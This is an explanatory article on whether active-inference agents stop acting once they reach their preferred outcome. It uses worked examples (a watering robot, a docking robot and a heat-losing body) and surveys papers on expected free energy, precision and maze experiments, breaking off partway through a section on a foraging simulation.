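# Do active-inference agents stop acting once their preferred outcome is reached?

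## What stopping means and how an active-inference agent chooses actions

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that began in neuroscience. Researchers use it to model behaviour in psychology and psychiatry, and to build artificial agents in machine learning and robotics. An active-inference agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and a separate set of probabilities that encodes which outcomes it prefers. It favours actions with a low expected free energy, a score that is lower when the agent's predicted outcomes resemble its preferred ones and when it expects the action to provide information.

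The score an active-inference agent uses to choose actions includes a divergence, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions, here the agent's predictions and its preferences. A divergence cannot fall below zero, so once predictions match preferences, the agent cannot improve that part of its score. A reward-maximising agent, which chooses actions to make its expected total reward as large as possible, may have no such limit, because a sum of rewards over an endless future can grow without bound. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, note that reinforcement learning researchers discount later rewards to keep that sum finite.

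Whether an active-inference agent eventually stops depends on the rest of the score, on how the agent turns scores into actions, and on what "stop" means.

### Predictions and preferences

In discrete-time active inference, the version relevant here, the agent receives an observation and performs an action at each time step. It usually cannot see the state of its environment directly, so it relies on a generative model. *A concise mathematical description of active inference in discrete time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2025) defines this model by the probabilities of the first state, of the next state given the current state and action, and of an observation given the state. After each observation, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the state.

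For each candidate sequence of actions, the agent uses its model to project its current belief forward one step at a time. This produces the predicted distribution Q, which gives the probabilities of future states or observations if the agent follows that sequence. The active-inference literature calls an action sequence a "policy", which can be confusing because in reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that assigns actions to states.

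The preference distribution, C, gives higher probability to outcomes the agent prefers more. It stays the same whichever sequence of actions the agent considers, and the designer normally has to specify it in advance. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) distinguishes hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it over several.

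The usual measure of mismatch between Q and C is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL[Q ‖ C] = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / C(x) )

The sum runs over the possible outcomes x, and the result is in nats if the logarithms are natural. It is zero only when Q and C are identical, and infinite if Q gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under C.

For example, a plant-watering robot might have a soil sensor with two readings, moist and dry, and a preference distribution that gives moist 0.8 and dry 0.2. If an action sequence leads it to predict each reading with probability 0.5, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.223 nats. If it predicts moist with probability 0.8, the divergence is zero. If it predicts moist with certainty, the divergence is ln(1/0.8), the same 0.223 nats as for the 0.5 prediction, even though moist is the reading it prefers.

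This is odd if one reads C as a list of rewards. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a reward maximiser, which tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, from an agent that matches a distribution, which tries to meet outcomes in proportion to their preferred probabilities. The two can coincide if preferences are sharp enough. The phrase "reaching the preferred outcome" is therefore slightly misleading, because the divergence is zero only when the whole distributions match, and reaching the single most preferred outcome may not make them match.

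### Expected free energy in two forms

Expected free energy, G, adds a second consideration to this mismatch. Researchers disagree about how to derive it, but two ways of writing it are common. For an action sequence π, with preferences over observations o and hidden states s, the first is:

G(π) = KL[Q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

The first term is risk, the divergence of predicted from preferred outcomes. The second is ambiguity, the expected uncertainty about observations when the underlying state is known. H stands for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in a distribution, and E for an average over the predicted states. The second way of writing G is:

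G(π) = E[ −ln C(o) ] − E[ KL[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)] ]

The first term is the expected negative log preference, which is small when the agent expects outcomes to which C gives high probability. The subtracted term is epistemic value, the information the agent expects to gain from the sequence. It measures how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs about hidden states.

Van Oostrum and colleagues prove the two forms equal with one application of Bayes' rule. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about observations that would remain if the agent knew the state. Epistemic value is the agent's total uncertainty about what it will observe, minus ambiguity. Risk is the expected negative log preference minus the same total uncertainty. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives the expected negative log preference minus epistemic value, which is the second form.

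The watering robot example shows how the terms trade off against each other. The figures are in nats. A working sensor always reveals the soil's state, while the broken sensor shows moist 80 percent of the time regardless of the soil's state.

| Situation | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected negative log preference | Epistemic value | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working sensor, soil moist with probability 0.5 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.693 | 0.223 |
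| Working sensor, soil moist with probability 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Working sensor, soil certainly moist | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| Broken sensor, soil moist with probability 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

The second and last rows are directly relevant to stopping. In the second, the robot still expects to learn half a nat from its next reading, but G is zero because that information offsets half a nat of expected cost. In the last row, risk is zero because the readings come out in the preferred proportions, although the soil may well be dry. Ambiguity keeps that situation from scoring well.

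In the first form, the agent favors action sequences whose outcomes should turn up in the preferred proportions (low risk) and that lead to states where observations are a reliable guide to the state (low ambiguity). *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues, 2024) compares the preference for low ambiguity to a person who lost their keys at night and looks first under the streetlight, where a look will settle whether the keys are there. In the second form, the agent favors sequences that pursue the most preferred outcomes outright (low expected negative log preference) and that should teach it something it does not yet know (high epistemic value). Many versions extend epistemic value to the agent's own model. Torresan and colleagues, for example, subtract two "novelty" terms from G, one for what the agent expects to learn about how states produce observations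 and one for what it expects to learn about how actions change states.

Papers differ on whether preferences are over observations or states, which affects what counts as a match. Van Oostrum and colleagues and Sajid and colleagues define them over observations, as in the formulas above. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) and *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) define risk over states. If the watering robot's preferences were about the soil instead of the reading, the broken sensor would not bring risk to zero, and the bottom row would show a risk of 0.223 and a G of 0.724. The second form would still give 0.500, but for preferences over states it gives only a lower bound on G, as the 2024 paper by Da Costa and colleagues states. When the agent observes states directly, ambiguity is zero and G is just the divergence. The argument for stopping looks strongest in this case, which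 the 2020 paper by Da Costa and colleagues describes as "reaching and remaining at a target distribution".

Papers also differ in what they mean by "risk". *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026) uses the word for the expected negative log preference alone. For the robot, that quantity is 0.500 when Q and C match and falls to 0.223 when moist is certain, so it gives no reason to expect satisfaction at the match. Zero risk also doesn't necessarily mean that an agent has what it wants. In *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022), the designer may leave some observed variables without preferences, which sets their risk to zero.

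### From scores to actions

The agent does not simply compute G and halt when it is low enough. It compares action sequences and gives each a probability through a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

P(π) ∝ E(π) exp( −γ G(π) )

The precision γ sets how strongly differences in G affect the choice. E(π) is a habit prior, a weight for sequences the agent usually follows, and many treatments leave it out.

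Suppose the robot has two options, the better one with a G of zero and the other with a G of 0.223. It takes the better option with probability 0.56 at a precision of 1, barely more than chance, and with probability 0.90 at a precision of 10. If the precision is 1 and habit favours the worse option by three to one, the better option's probability drops to 0.29.

Van Oostrum and colleagues work through an example in a T-shaped maze, where a reward lies in the left or right arm and a cue at a separate location shows which. Their agent visits the cue and learns that the reward is on the right. Epistemic value is then zero, because no uncertainty about the reward's location remains. The probabilities for the agent's next move are 0.52 for the right arm, 0.08 for the left arm, and 0.20 each for the centre and for staying at the cue. The preference values are 3 for reward, 2 for no reward and 1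 for loss, and treating them as logarithms reproduces the printed probabilities. With preferences this mild, the agent knows where the reward is but chooses another location almost half the time. Other designs add up the probabilities of all action sequences that begin with the same action and choose the action with the largest total, which removes most of this randomness.

The softmax depends only on differences in G between sequences. Adding 5 nats to every sequence's score leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels. Two options that both score zero are therefore split evenly, just like two that both score 5, so a score of zero doesn't make the agent stop. To stay still, the agent needs an available action that changes nothing (an idle action), and it has to score better than the alternatives. If moving scores just as well, the agent has no reason to prefer rest.

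Stopping is not a single decision either. At each step van Oostrum and colleagues' agent samples a whole action sequence, carries out its first action, discards the rest and plans again. An agent that stands still for a hundred steps has chosen the idle action a hundred times. (A simulation may of course end after a fixed number of steps, but that is the experimenter's doing.)

### Four behaviours that can pass for stopping

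An observer who says an agent "stopped" once it was satisfied could mean any of four behaviours, which have different causes.

The agent may cease to act. It chooses the idle action now and keeps choosing it, because that action scores much better than every alternative and nothing later changes this. If the agent samples its actions, it ceases only to a degree, because the alternatives keep some probability at any finite precision.

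The agent may act only to correct deviations. It rests while the idle action keeps predicted outcomes close to preferred ones, and moves when something pushes them apart and another action scores better. This looks the same as ceasing until the agent is disturbed, either deliberately or by its surroundings. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) simulates a case in which the disturbance never stops. The agent lives on a grid of 25 cells with food sources in two opposite corners, loses a unit of energy at every step, and prefers all states equally except the one with no energy left. With a high precision, it settles at one food source and stays nearby. I would be wary of calling this rest, because the agent has stopped travelling but still has to keep itself fed.

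An agent that has reached its preferred outcome may start to explore. Once its options serve its preferences equally well, it chooses between them by their epistemic value. *Realising Active Inference in Variational Message Passing* (2021) describes the opposite order, in which an agent gathers information while there is uncertainty to reduce and then exploits what it knows. The maze agent does this when it visits the cue first. Sajid and colleagues argue that even an agent without preferences has a reason to act, because some actions would improve its model of the world. This reason can also disappear once the agent has nothing left to learn.

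Finally, the agent may choose among actions without favoring any of them. This happens when all its options have the same score, or when the precision is too low for the differences to matter, so chance or habit determines what it does. In the T-maze, for example, an agent that has entered an arm stays there whichever of the four actions it selects. All four therefore have the same G, and without a habit prior each has a probability of one quarter. The agent's motivation has ended in the sense that no action is better for it than another, but it keeps selecting actions.

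An agent can act unpredictably from one moment to the next without exploring much, because random steps tend to cancel out. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared simulations of their active-inference agent with those of an agent that has no preferences and seeks as varied a future as possible. At a precision of 0.8, the two chose their actions with similar randomness and survived for similar lengths of time, but the variety-seeking agent travelled between the food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active-inference agent only 3.8 times. Raising the precision from 0.5 to 10 cut the spread of the active-inference agent's visits over the grid from 2.7 nats to 0.7, where a perfectly even spread would be 3.2.

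The same agent chose most randomly when it was well fed, and its choices became more directed as its energy ran down. At high precision, the randomness nearly vanished at every energy level. In this simulation, at least, the well-fed agent kept acting, but its actions were less directed unless precision was high.

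## An agent already at its preferred place

The simplest test of whether satisfaction ends action starts with an agent that is already at its preferred place, can see that it is there, and knows what each of its actions will do. Suppose a warehouse robot is sitting on its charging dock. Its preference distribution C gives the dock a probability of 0.9 and the rest of the floor, which counts as one place, 0.1. At each time step the robot can stay put, back off and dock again, or drive away. Redocking misses one time in ten, whether the robot starts from the dock or the floor, and driving away always puts it on the floor.

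The robot observes its location directly and has nothing left to learn about how its actions work, so its expected free energy, G, is just the risk.

### Staying, re-docking and leaving

If the robot stays, it predicts the dock with certainty, and the risk is ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. If it re-docks, it predicts the dock with probability 0.9 and the floor with probability 0.1. These probabilities match its preferences exactly, so the risk is zero. If it leaves, the risk is ln(1/0.1), or 2.303 nats.

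At a precision of 1, the softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.9, 1 and 0.1. The weights add up to 2, so the robot stays with probability 0.45, re-docks with probability 0.50 and leaves with probability 0.05. The table also shows a preference wholly for the dock and an agent that maximises reward instead, both of which are discussed below.

| Action | Chance of ending on the dock | Risk if C gives the dock 0.9 | Choice probability at precision 1 | Risk if C gives the dock 1 | Expected reward, if reward is ln C with the dock at 0.9 |
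|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 0.105 | 0.45 | 0 | −0.105 |
| Re-dock | 0.9 | 0 | 0.50 | infinite | −0.325 |
| Leave | 0 | 2.303 | 0.05 | infinite | −2.303 |

So the best-scoring option is the manoeuvre that sometimes drops the robot on the floor. As with the watering robot's moist soil, being sure of the best outcome does not perfectly match the robot's preferences. If the robot always chooses this manoeuvre, it re-docks at every step and never comes to rest, spending 90 percent of its time on the dock in the long run.

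Raising the precision does not keep the robot on its dock, although *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference* (2020) associates higher precision with goal-directedness. At a precision of 10, the robot re-docks with probability 0.74 and stays with probability 0.26, because moving scores better than staying.

The result depends on an action with an uncertain outcome. Without the re-docking manoeuvre, the robot can only stay, with a risk of 0.105, or leave, with a risk of 2.303. A robot with high precision then stays for good, even though its risk never reaches zero. Choosing randomly between staying and leaving can't improve its score, because the standard scheme scores each action sequence separately, not the mixture.

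At a precision of 1, the same two-option robot stays with probability 0.9 and leaves with probability 0.1. When each action leads to one place for certain, the softmax weight of an action is the probability that C gives to that place, so the agent visits places in their preferred proportions. An observer who saw a robot spend a tenth of its time off the dock could not tell whether its score favoured variety or its choice rule was noisy.

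### A preference for the dock alone

Now suppose C assigns all its probability to the dock. Staying has a risk of ln(1/1), which is zero. Re-docking and leaving both have infinite risk, because each gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under C. The robot therefore stays with probability 1 at any precision above zero, so the argument for stopping works in this case.

However, if the latch on the dock had any chance of giving way, staying would score infinity too, and the robot would have no basis for preferring it to driving off. Designers can avoid this by giving the other states a tiny probability, as Torresan and colleagues do in their hard goals.

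If C gives the dock a probability of 0.999, staying scores better than re-docking (0.001 against 0.367), but at a precision of 1 the robot still re-docks with probability 0.41. At a precision of 10, this falls to 0.03. Staying scores better only if C gives the dock more than about 0.963, so even a robot that prefers the dock at 0.95 does better by re-docking.

### Actions with the same result

Suppose the robot can also flash its lights, which doesn't affect its location. C covers only location, so flashing the lights has the same predicted distribution as staying, and therefore the same score, whatever the preferences are. If C puts all its probability on the dock, both actions score zero and the robot flashes its lights on half its steps. With nine such actions, it would be idle on only one step in ten, and its risk would still be zero throughout. Precision has no effect because it multiplies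 the difference between the scores, which is zero.

An agent that always takes the most probable action, as in the scheme Da Costa and colleagues analyse in their paper on reward maximisation, needs a rule for breaking such a tie. The choice may depend on the order in which the programmer listed the actions.

To make the robot prefer idleness, the designer has to add something, such as a habit prior. If that prior favours staying over flashing the lights by three to one, the robot stays with probability 0.75. Raising the precision doesn't change this probability, because precision multiplies G, not the habit prior.

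A preference against effort works through G itself. Let C also cover power use, independently of location, with 0.8 for using none and 0.2 for using some. Staying then costs an extra 0.223 nats and flashing the lights an extra 1.609. The robot prefers staying by four to one at a precision of 1 and by about a million to one at a precision of 10. (This preference is also a distribution to match, however. If the robot had an action that flashed the lights one time in five, it would score better than either.)

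Control as inference, a family of reinforcement learning methods that treat choosing actions as probabilistic inference, has something like a habit prior in its objective. It penalises an agent for choosing actions in proportions that differ from a prior over actions. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, suggest that this prior could favour small actions to represent the energy that actions use. The usual uniform prior instead encourages an agent to vary its actions. This gives the agent a positive reason to alternate between staying idle and flashing its lights, whereas the active-inference robot merely has no reason not to.

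### Matching a distribution or seeking its peak

A reward-maximising agent behaves differently on the same dock. If its reward for being in a place is ln C, it ranks the dock above the floor, as the robot does. Its expected reward is −0.105 for staying, 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325 for re-docking, and −2.303 for leaving, so it stays. Like the robot, it is indifferent between staying and flashing the lights, because both bring the same reward, so such ties are not unique to active inference.

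The two agents' objectives differ by one term. When the agent observes states directly,

G(π) = −E[ ln C(s) ] − H[ Q(s | π) ]

The first term is the reward-maximising agent's objective with the sign reversed. The second subtracts the entropy of the predicted outcomes, so uncertainty about where the agent will end up counts in an action's favour. Staying and leaving have certain results and therefore zero entropy. Re-docking has an entropy of 0.325 nats, which exactly cancels its expected cost.

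Millidge, Seth and Buckley use this difference to classify objectives in general. An agent with what they call an evidence objective maximises the expected log probability of its outcomes under the desired distribution, which leads it to the distribution's peak. An agent with a divergence objective minimises risk, which leads it to reproduce the whole distribution.

One example compares the evidence and divergence objectives using a desired distribution with two humps, the sum of two bell curves centred on 1 and 4. A predicted distribution, also built from two bell curves, was fitted to it by adjusting their centres and widths. Under the evidence objective, the prediction collapsed to an extremely sharp spike at the desired distribution's highest point, while under the divergence objective it matched the whole distribution almost exactly.

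Millidge and colleagues also use divergence objectives to explain probability matching in human choices. If one option wins 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, people often choose the poorer option about a tenth of the time. They then win 82 percent of the time, whereas always choosing the better option would win 90 percent. Millidge and colleagues argue that minimising a divergence produces this behaviour, so it need not be a simple error.

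I think this explanation depends heavily on the choice of desired distribution. A person who wanted only to win would put nearly all their preference on winning, and would then minimize the divergence by picking the better option every time. Matching follows only if people want something close to the proportions they end up with. The dock example depends on the same choice. The robot re-docks because C is set to 0.9, and whoever set it decides whether 0.9 means "be here nine times in ten" or "this is much better than the alternative."

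The two objectives also rank the options identically when every action has only one possible result, because no option then has any entropy. Millidge and colleagues expect an agent in a deterministic environment to converge on the evidence objective once it has learned all there is to learn. For a robot without the re-docking manoeuvre, the two objectives already agree.

When some states are hidden, G differs from the divergence objective because it also includes ambiguity. Millidge and colleagues write that G is an upper bound on the divergence only when the expected information gain exceeds the entropy of the observations. But by their own equation, G is an upper bound only when the information gain does not exceed the entropy, which is always true for an agent that performs exact Bayesian inference.

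### How sharper preferences lead to reward maximisation

Da Costa and colleagues work out when an agent that matches preferences becomes one that maximises reward. They define the preference distribution from a reward function R:

C(s) ∝ exp( β R(s) )

β measures how strongly the agent is motivated to occupy the most rewarding states. At β = 0, the agent prefers all states equally. As β grows, its preference distribution narrows, and in the limit only the states with the highest reward have any probability. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit, the action sequences that minimise G also maximise expected reward.

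With a reward of 1 on the dock and 0 on the floor, the robot's preference of 0.9 corresponds to a β of about 2.2. Re-docking gives up 0.1 of expected reward and gains 0.325 nats of entropy, so staying scores better once 0.1β exceeds 0.325, or β exceeds 3.25. That β corresponds to the threshold of 0.963. In this example, at least, if the robot's precision is high, it doesn't need to be near the limit to behave like a reward-maximising agent.

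The parameters β and γ are easy to confuse because both seem to make an agent more decisive. Raising β gives more weight to reward alone, while raising the precision γ gives more weight to both reward and entropy. So when β is 2.2, the robot won't settle on its dock however high γ is, but it will if β is raised modestly.

Even in the limit, when several sequences maximise reward, the agent chooses those with the greatest entropy of future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping options open. When states are hidden, it weighs that entropy against ambiguity, so it also favours places where its observations are informative about the state.

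This tie-break can keep an agent moving after it has reached a preferred place. Suppose there are two equally good docks, so that in the limit C gives each a probability of 0.5. Staying on one has a risk of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, but an action that sends the robot to either dock with equal probability has a risk of zero. The robot therefore prefers to move between the docks at random, even though C gives the floor zero probability. A reward-maximising agent would be indifferent between staying and moving. If the robot can only stay or move to the other dock with certainty, the entropies are equal and the tie remains.

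Ties can also arise between actions with different consequences. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, describes a paraglider choosing between two mountains. The first climb has a 0.6 probability of success and a reward of 1 if it succeeds, while the second has a 0.4 probability of success and a reward of 1.5. Failure brings no reward. Both options have an expected reward of 0.6 and an entropy of 0.673 nats, so an active-inference agent is indifferent between them. Neither quantity depends on β, so sharper preferences would not break the tie. Kuhn points out that a risk-averse expected-utility agent would choose the first mountain.

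The result also depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard scheme is optimal for reward only when the agent looks one step ahead. Sophisticated inference, a version in which the agent scores each action assuming it will choose well afterwards, is optimal for any finite number of steps. Both results assume that the agent knows how its actions change the environment and infers hidden states exactly.

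The standard scheme falls short because it scores fixed sequences of actions, which can't respond to what happens along the way. Suppose the robot is two moves from its dock. It can take a ramp that leads there with probability 0.6, or a corridor that ends at two doors. One door, equally likely to be the left or the right, leads to the dock, and the robot will see which one when it gets there. A plan that commits to either door in advance succeeds with probability 0.5, so with sharp preferences the standard scheme chooses the ramp. Sophisticated inference chooses the corridor because it takes into account that the robot will pick the correct door after seeing which one it is.

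This limitation matters much less for a robot that is already on the dock. If choosing "stay" always keeps it there, the fixed sequence "stay, stay, stay" earns the highest possible reward at every step, and the robot has nothing to respond to. The difference between the schemes would matter if something kept pushing the robot off.

### Why arrival does not use up a preference

In active inference, a preference normally still applies after the agent has reached the preferred state. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* describes preferences as a steady-state density, which means a distribution over states to which the system returns after a perturbation. For a plan of several steps, Da Costa and colleagues approximate the expected free energy G by adding up the divergence at each future step, and the preferences C appear in every term.

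If the robot plans to stay on its dock for ten steps, the total is 1.05 nats. If it plans to spend one of those steps on the floor, the total rises by 2.197 nats, however long the robot has already been on the dock. An agent with a fixed goal hurries towards it for the same reason, because each step sooner that it arrives lowers the total by 2.197 nats.

With soft preferences, an agent accumulates a penalty even while resting at the best place. At 0.105 nats per step, a hundred steps on the dock add up to 10.5 nats, and the total for an endless stay would be infinite. Reinforcement learning researchers discount later rewards to avoid the same problem. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, avoid it by having agents consider the future only up to a finite horizon. Sajid and colleagues argue that active inference also discounts the future naturally, since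 an agent's predictions become less precise further ahead.

Adding up the steps one by one gives a perfect score to the plan "re-dock once, then stay wherever you are", because the robot predicts the dock with probability 0.9 at every step and the divergence is therefore always zero. In any actual run, though, the robot would be on the dock the whole time or on the floor the whole time. The exact version of G accounts for this by comparing whole trajectories. Over two steps, it gives the plan a score of 0.325, which is worse than the 0.211 for staying twice.

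The robot wouldn't carry out the resting part of this plan anyway, because after it re-docks, it sees where it has landed and plans again. If it is on the dock, staying there for the next step again carries a penalty of 0.105, so the best-scoring plans again begin with re-docking and leave resting for later.

A designer can make preferences change over time. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) allows a different preference distribution at each time step. The shaped goals in Torresan and colleagues' experiments do too, giving an agent a series of intermediate positions to reach. A designer could use this to remove the robot's preference for the dock once its battery was full.

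The robot would still act if its preference were made flat. If C gives the dock and the floor 0.5 each, staying and leaving both score 0.693, and re-docking scores 0.368. The robot re-docks because that option leaves its location least certain. More generally, Da Costa and colleagues note that without preferences, an agent that observes everything maximises the entropy of its future states. To make the robot indifferent to its location, the designer would have to remove location from the score.

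A designer who wants an agent to stand still at its goal can specify that as a separate preference. *Forward and Backward Inference in Spatial Cognition*, which models navigation as probabilistic inference but does not use expected free energy, includes a simulation with several goals. The agent should reach a location with a particular smell, stay a certain distance from the nearest wall, and keep its speed close to a target value so that it is stationary at that location. These goals apply at every time point. The preference for standing still doesn't follow from the preference for the location.

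### Why agents in maze demonstrations stop

Many published demonstrations of active inference show an agent finding its way through a small maze to a goal, where the simulation ends. The designs of these experiments suggest that the agent stops for more mundane reasons than having reached its preferred outcome.

In Torresan and colleagues' experiment, the agent starts in the top left corner of a three-by-three grid, and the goal is in the bottom right corner, four moves away. Each episode has five time steps, including the starting one, so the agent can reach the goal only at the last step, with no time left to act there. Only six of the 256 possible sequences of four actions reach the goal. Agents with hard goals and intermediate targets succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. This is good evidence that they could find the goal, but the experiment didn't test whether they would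 have stayed there.

The T-maze usually has an equally short time limit. The version in Da Costa and colleagues' 2024 paper on agency has two time steps, and the rewarded arm pays 1,000 dollars for each step spent there. The active-inference agent visits the cue first, enters the correct arm on the second step and finishes with 1,000 dollars. It would presumably have collected another 1,000 by staying for a third step, but the task ends after the second. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, the agent also visits the cue first, and its beliefs cover a planning horizon of four steps.

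In other versions, the agent cannot leave the arm it enters. Kuhn compares the 2024 paper with a 2022 book chapter by some of the same researchers. Both use a T-maze and two time periods, but in the chapter the arms are absorbing states, meaning the agent must stay in the one it enters. In the 2024 version, the agent can leave an arm to correct a wrong guess. The T-maze in van Oostrum and colleagues' paper, described earlier, also has arms that the agent cannot leave.

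In these experiments, the agent stops because the trial has run out or because it has no way to leave. The T-maze is a reasonable design for studying whether an agent looks for information before committing to a choice, but it can't show whether an agent stops acting because it has reached its preferred outcome.

The trap can also hide an agent's tendency to leave its preferred place. Suppose van Oostrum and colleagues' agent, with its mild preferences, could move from the rewarded arm to any other location and still chose each move by looking one step ahead. At each step in that arm, it would stay with a probability of about 0.53. A demonstration that an agent stops acting because it has reached its goal would need an exit from the goal, an idle action and enough time after arrival for the agent to use either.

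## A body that loses heat

The robot in the previous section could rest on its dock because nothing pushed it off. A warm-blooded animal constantly loses heat, so its body won't stay at the preferred temperature for long unless the animal acts.

A simple active-inference model of such a body has one regulated quantity, temperature, which the agent reads directly. The preference distribution C is a Gaussian, or bell curve. Its centre is the set point, the temperature the agent most prefers, and its variance determines how much the agent tolerates departures from the set point. If the predicted distribution Q is also Gaussian, the divergence has an exact formula. For a predicted mean μ and variance σ², and a preferred mean m and variance v,

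KL[Q ‖ C] = ½ [ (μ − m)²/v + σ²/v − 1 − ln(σ²/v) ]

The first term inside the brackets depends on how far the predicted temperature is from the set point. The rest depends only on the two variances and adds up to zero when they are equal. If both variances are 1, the divergence is half the squared distance from the set point.

### A pull that fades and reverses

Because the distance is squared, the agent gains less from each bit of warming as it gets closer to the set point. If the body is 2 units too cold, warming it by 0.1 lowers the divergence by 0.195 nats. If it is 0.5 units too cold, the same warming lowers the divergence by 0.045, and at the set point it raises the divergence by 0.005. The slope of the divergence is the distance from the set point divided by the preferred variance, so the pull towards the set point shrinks in proportion to the distance and reverses direction once the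 body is too warm.

The agent has a reason to stop heating at the set point, but the body keeps losing heat, so the agent soon has a reason to start again. An agent whose reward rose by a fixed amount with every degree would keep heating.

### Waiting, then heating

Suppose the body loses 0.5 units per time step, and the agent can either idle or run a heater that brings the body to the set point by the end of the step. Heating adds a penalty of 0.2 nats relative to idling, which a preference of 0.55 for using no power and 0.45 for using some would produce. The agent looks one step ahead and always takes the action with the lower score. Both variances are 1, and for simplicity the temperature always equals its predicted mean.

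| Temperature at the start of the step | Score for idling | Score for heating | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 above the set point | 0 | 0.2 | Idle |
| At the set point | 0.125 | 0.2 | Idle |
| 0.5 below | 0.5 | 0.2 | Heat |
| 1.0 below | 1.125 | 0.2 | Heat |

An agent that starts at the set point idles, because the resulting deviation of 0.5 units carries a penalty of only 0.125 nats. Idling again would leave it a full unit too cold, with a penalty of 0.5 nats, so it heats and returns to the set point. It repeats this cycle, heating at every second step, for as long as it exists.

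This is the correcting behaviour described at the start, but here the disturbance comes from the body itself. If the disturbance is slow, the pauses between corrections are easy to mistake for stopping. For example, if the body lost only 0.1 units per step, the agent would idle for six steps and heat on the seventh, so an observer who left after five steps would report that it had stopped.

The preferred variance also affects when the agent heats. If the preferred and predicted variances were both 0.25, the first loss of heat would already carry a penalty of 0.5 nats, and the agent would heat at every step. If both were 4, it would idle twice before heating. At lower precision, the agent's choices depend less on its temperature. At a precision of 10, the original agent idles at the set point with probability 0.68 and heats half a unit below it with probability 0.95, but at a precision of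 1 these probabilities fall to 0.52 and 0.57.

Looking only one step ahead happens to work well for this agent. The penalty for its cycle averages 0.163 nats per step, compared with 0.2 for heating at every step and 0.275 for idling twice between heatings. But if the penalty for heating were 0.6 nats, the agent would idle twice and average 0.408 per step, although heating every second step would average only 0.363. It would wait too long because its planning doesn't account for heat lost now making later steps colder too.

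### A mismatch at the set point

Zero risk also requires the predicted and preferred variances to match. If the agent predicts a mean temperature at the set point with a variance of 0.25, but its preferred variance is 1, the risk is ½(0.25 − 1 + ln 4), or 0.318 nats. The risk is positive because the predicted distribution is narrower than the preferred one, as it was for the robot that was certain to stay on its dock.

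If every action leaves the same variance, the extra 0.318 nats appear in every score, so the agent idles and heats at the same times as before. Now suppose the agent also has a less reliable heater that leaves the temperature at the set point on average, with a variance of 1. From the set point, idling scores 0.443, the accurate heater 0.518, and the unreliable one only 0.2. The agent runs the unreliable heater at every step, even at its preferred temperature and despite the penalty for heating, because the noise brings its predicted temperatures closer to the distribution it prefers.

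### Warming up before a cold draught

An agent that looks further ahead may also act at the set point because it expects a disturbance. Suppose both variances are 1 again, and the agent knows that a draught will take an extra 2 units of heat in the second step. Its heater can now add any amount up to 1.5 units per step, too little to offset the draught in the second step alone. Running it still carries a penalty of 0.2 nats, however much heat it adds.

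If the agent holds its temperature at the set point during the first step and then heats as much as it can, it ends up one unit too cold, for a total of 0.9 nats. It does better to warm itself to 0.5 units above the set point first. The draught then leaves it only 0.5 units too cold, for a total of 0.65 nats. An agent that looks one step ahead idles in the first step as usual and ends up 1.5 units too cold, for a total of 1.45 nats.

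Physiologists call this kind of preparation allostasis, as opposed to homeostasis, which keeps a quantity near its set point. Tschantz, Barca and colleagues (2022), in *Simulating homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed forms of interoceptive control using Active Inference*, simulated the regulation of quantities such as temperature, thirst and hunger. They assumed that an organism tries to reduce the difference between the bodily sensations it expects and those it has. They attribute homeostatic, allostatic and goal-directed control to different generative models within active inference. That fits the draught example, in which the agents share the same preferences and differ only in how far ahead they look.

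*Allostatic Self-efficacy*, a theoretical paper on fatigue and depression, describes allostasis as a temporary change in the preferences themselves. Higher-level predictions alter the set point, for example to raise heart rate and hormone levels before a possible fight. Both accounts predict that a body warms up before the cold arrives, but they differ on whether the agent was satisfied beforehand. If the set point has moved, the agent's present temperature is already wrong, whereas with a fixed set point its present temperature is right and it acts to prevent a future mismatch.

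### Simulated bodies with several needs

A body with several needs may not be able to satisfy them all in one place. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) simulates an active-inference agent on a grid of 36 cells, with two food tiles and two water tiles. The agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it eats or drinks automatically on a food or water tile. Its food and water reserves each have six levels. Both start full and fall by one level per step, and the agent dies if either reaches zero. Staying on a water tile gradually suffocates it, which isn't fatal but makes the tile a worse place to stay.

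The agent's preferences are concentrated near the full level of each need, so it begins every trial almost exactly in its preferred state. It plans three steps ahead and predicts that if it stays on an empty tile, both levels will fall to 4, then 3, then 2. It would die after five steps. Standing on a food tile prevents hunger but not thirst, so the agent must keep travelling between food and water to survive.

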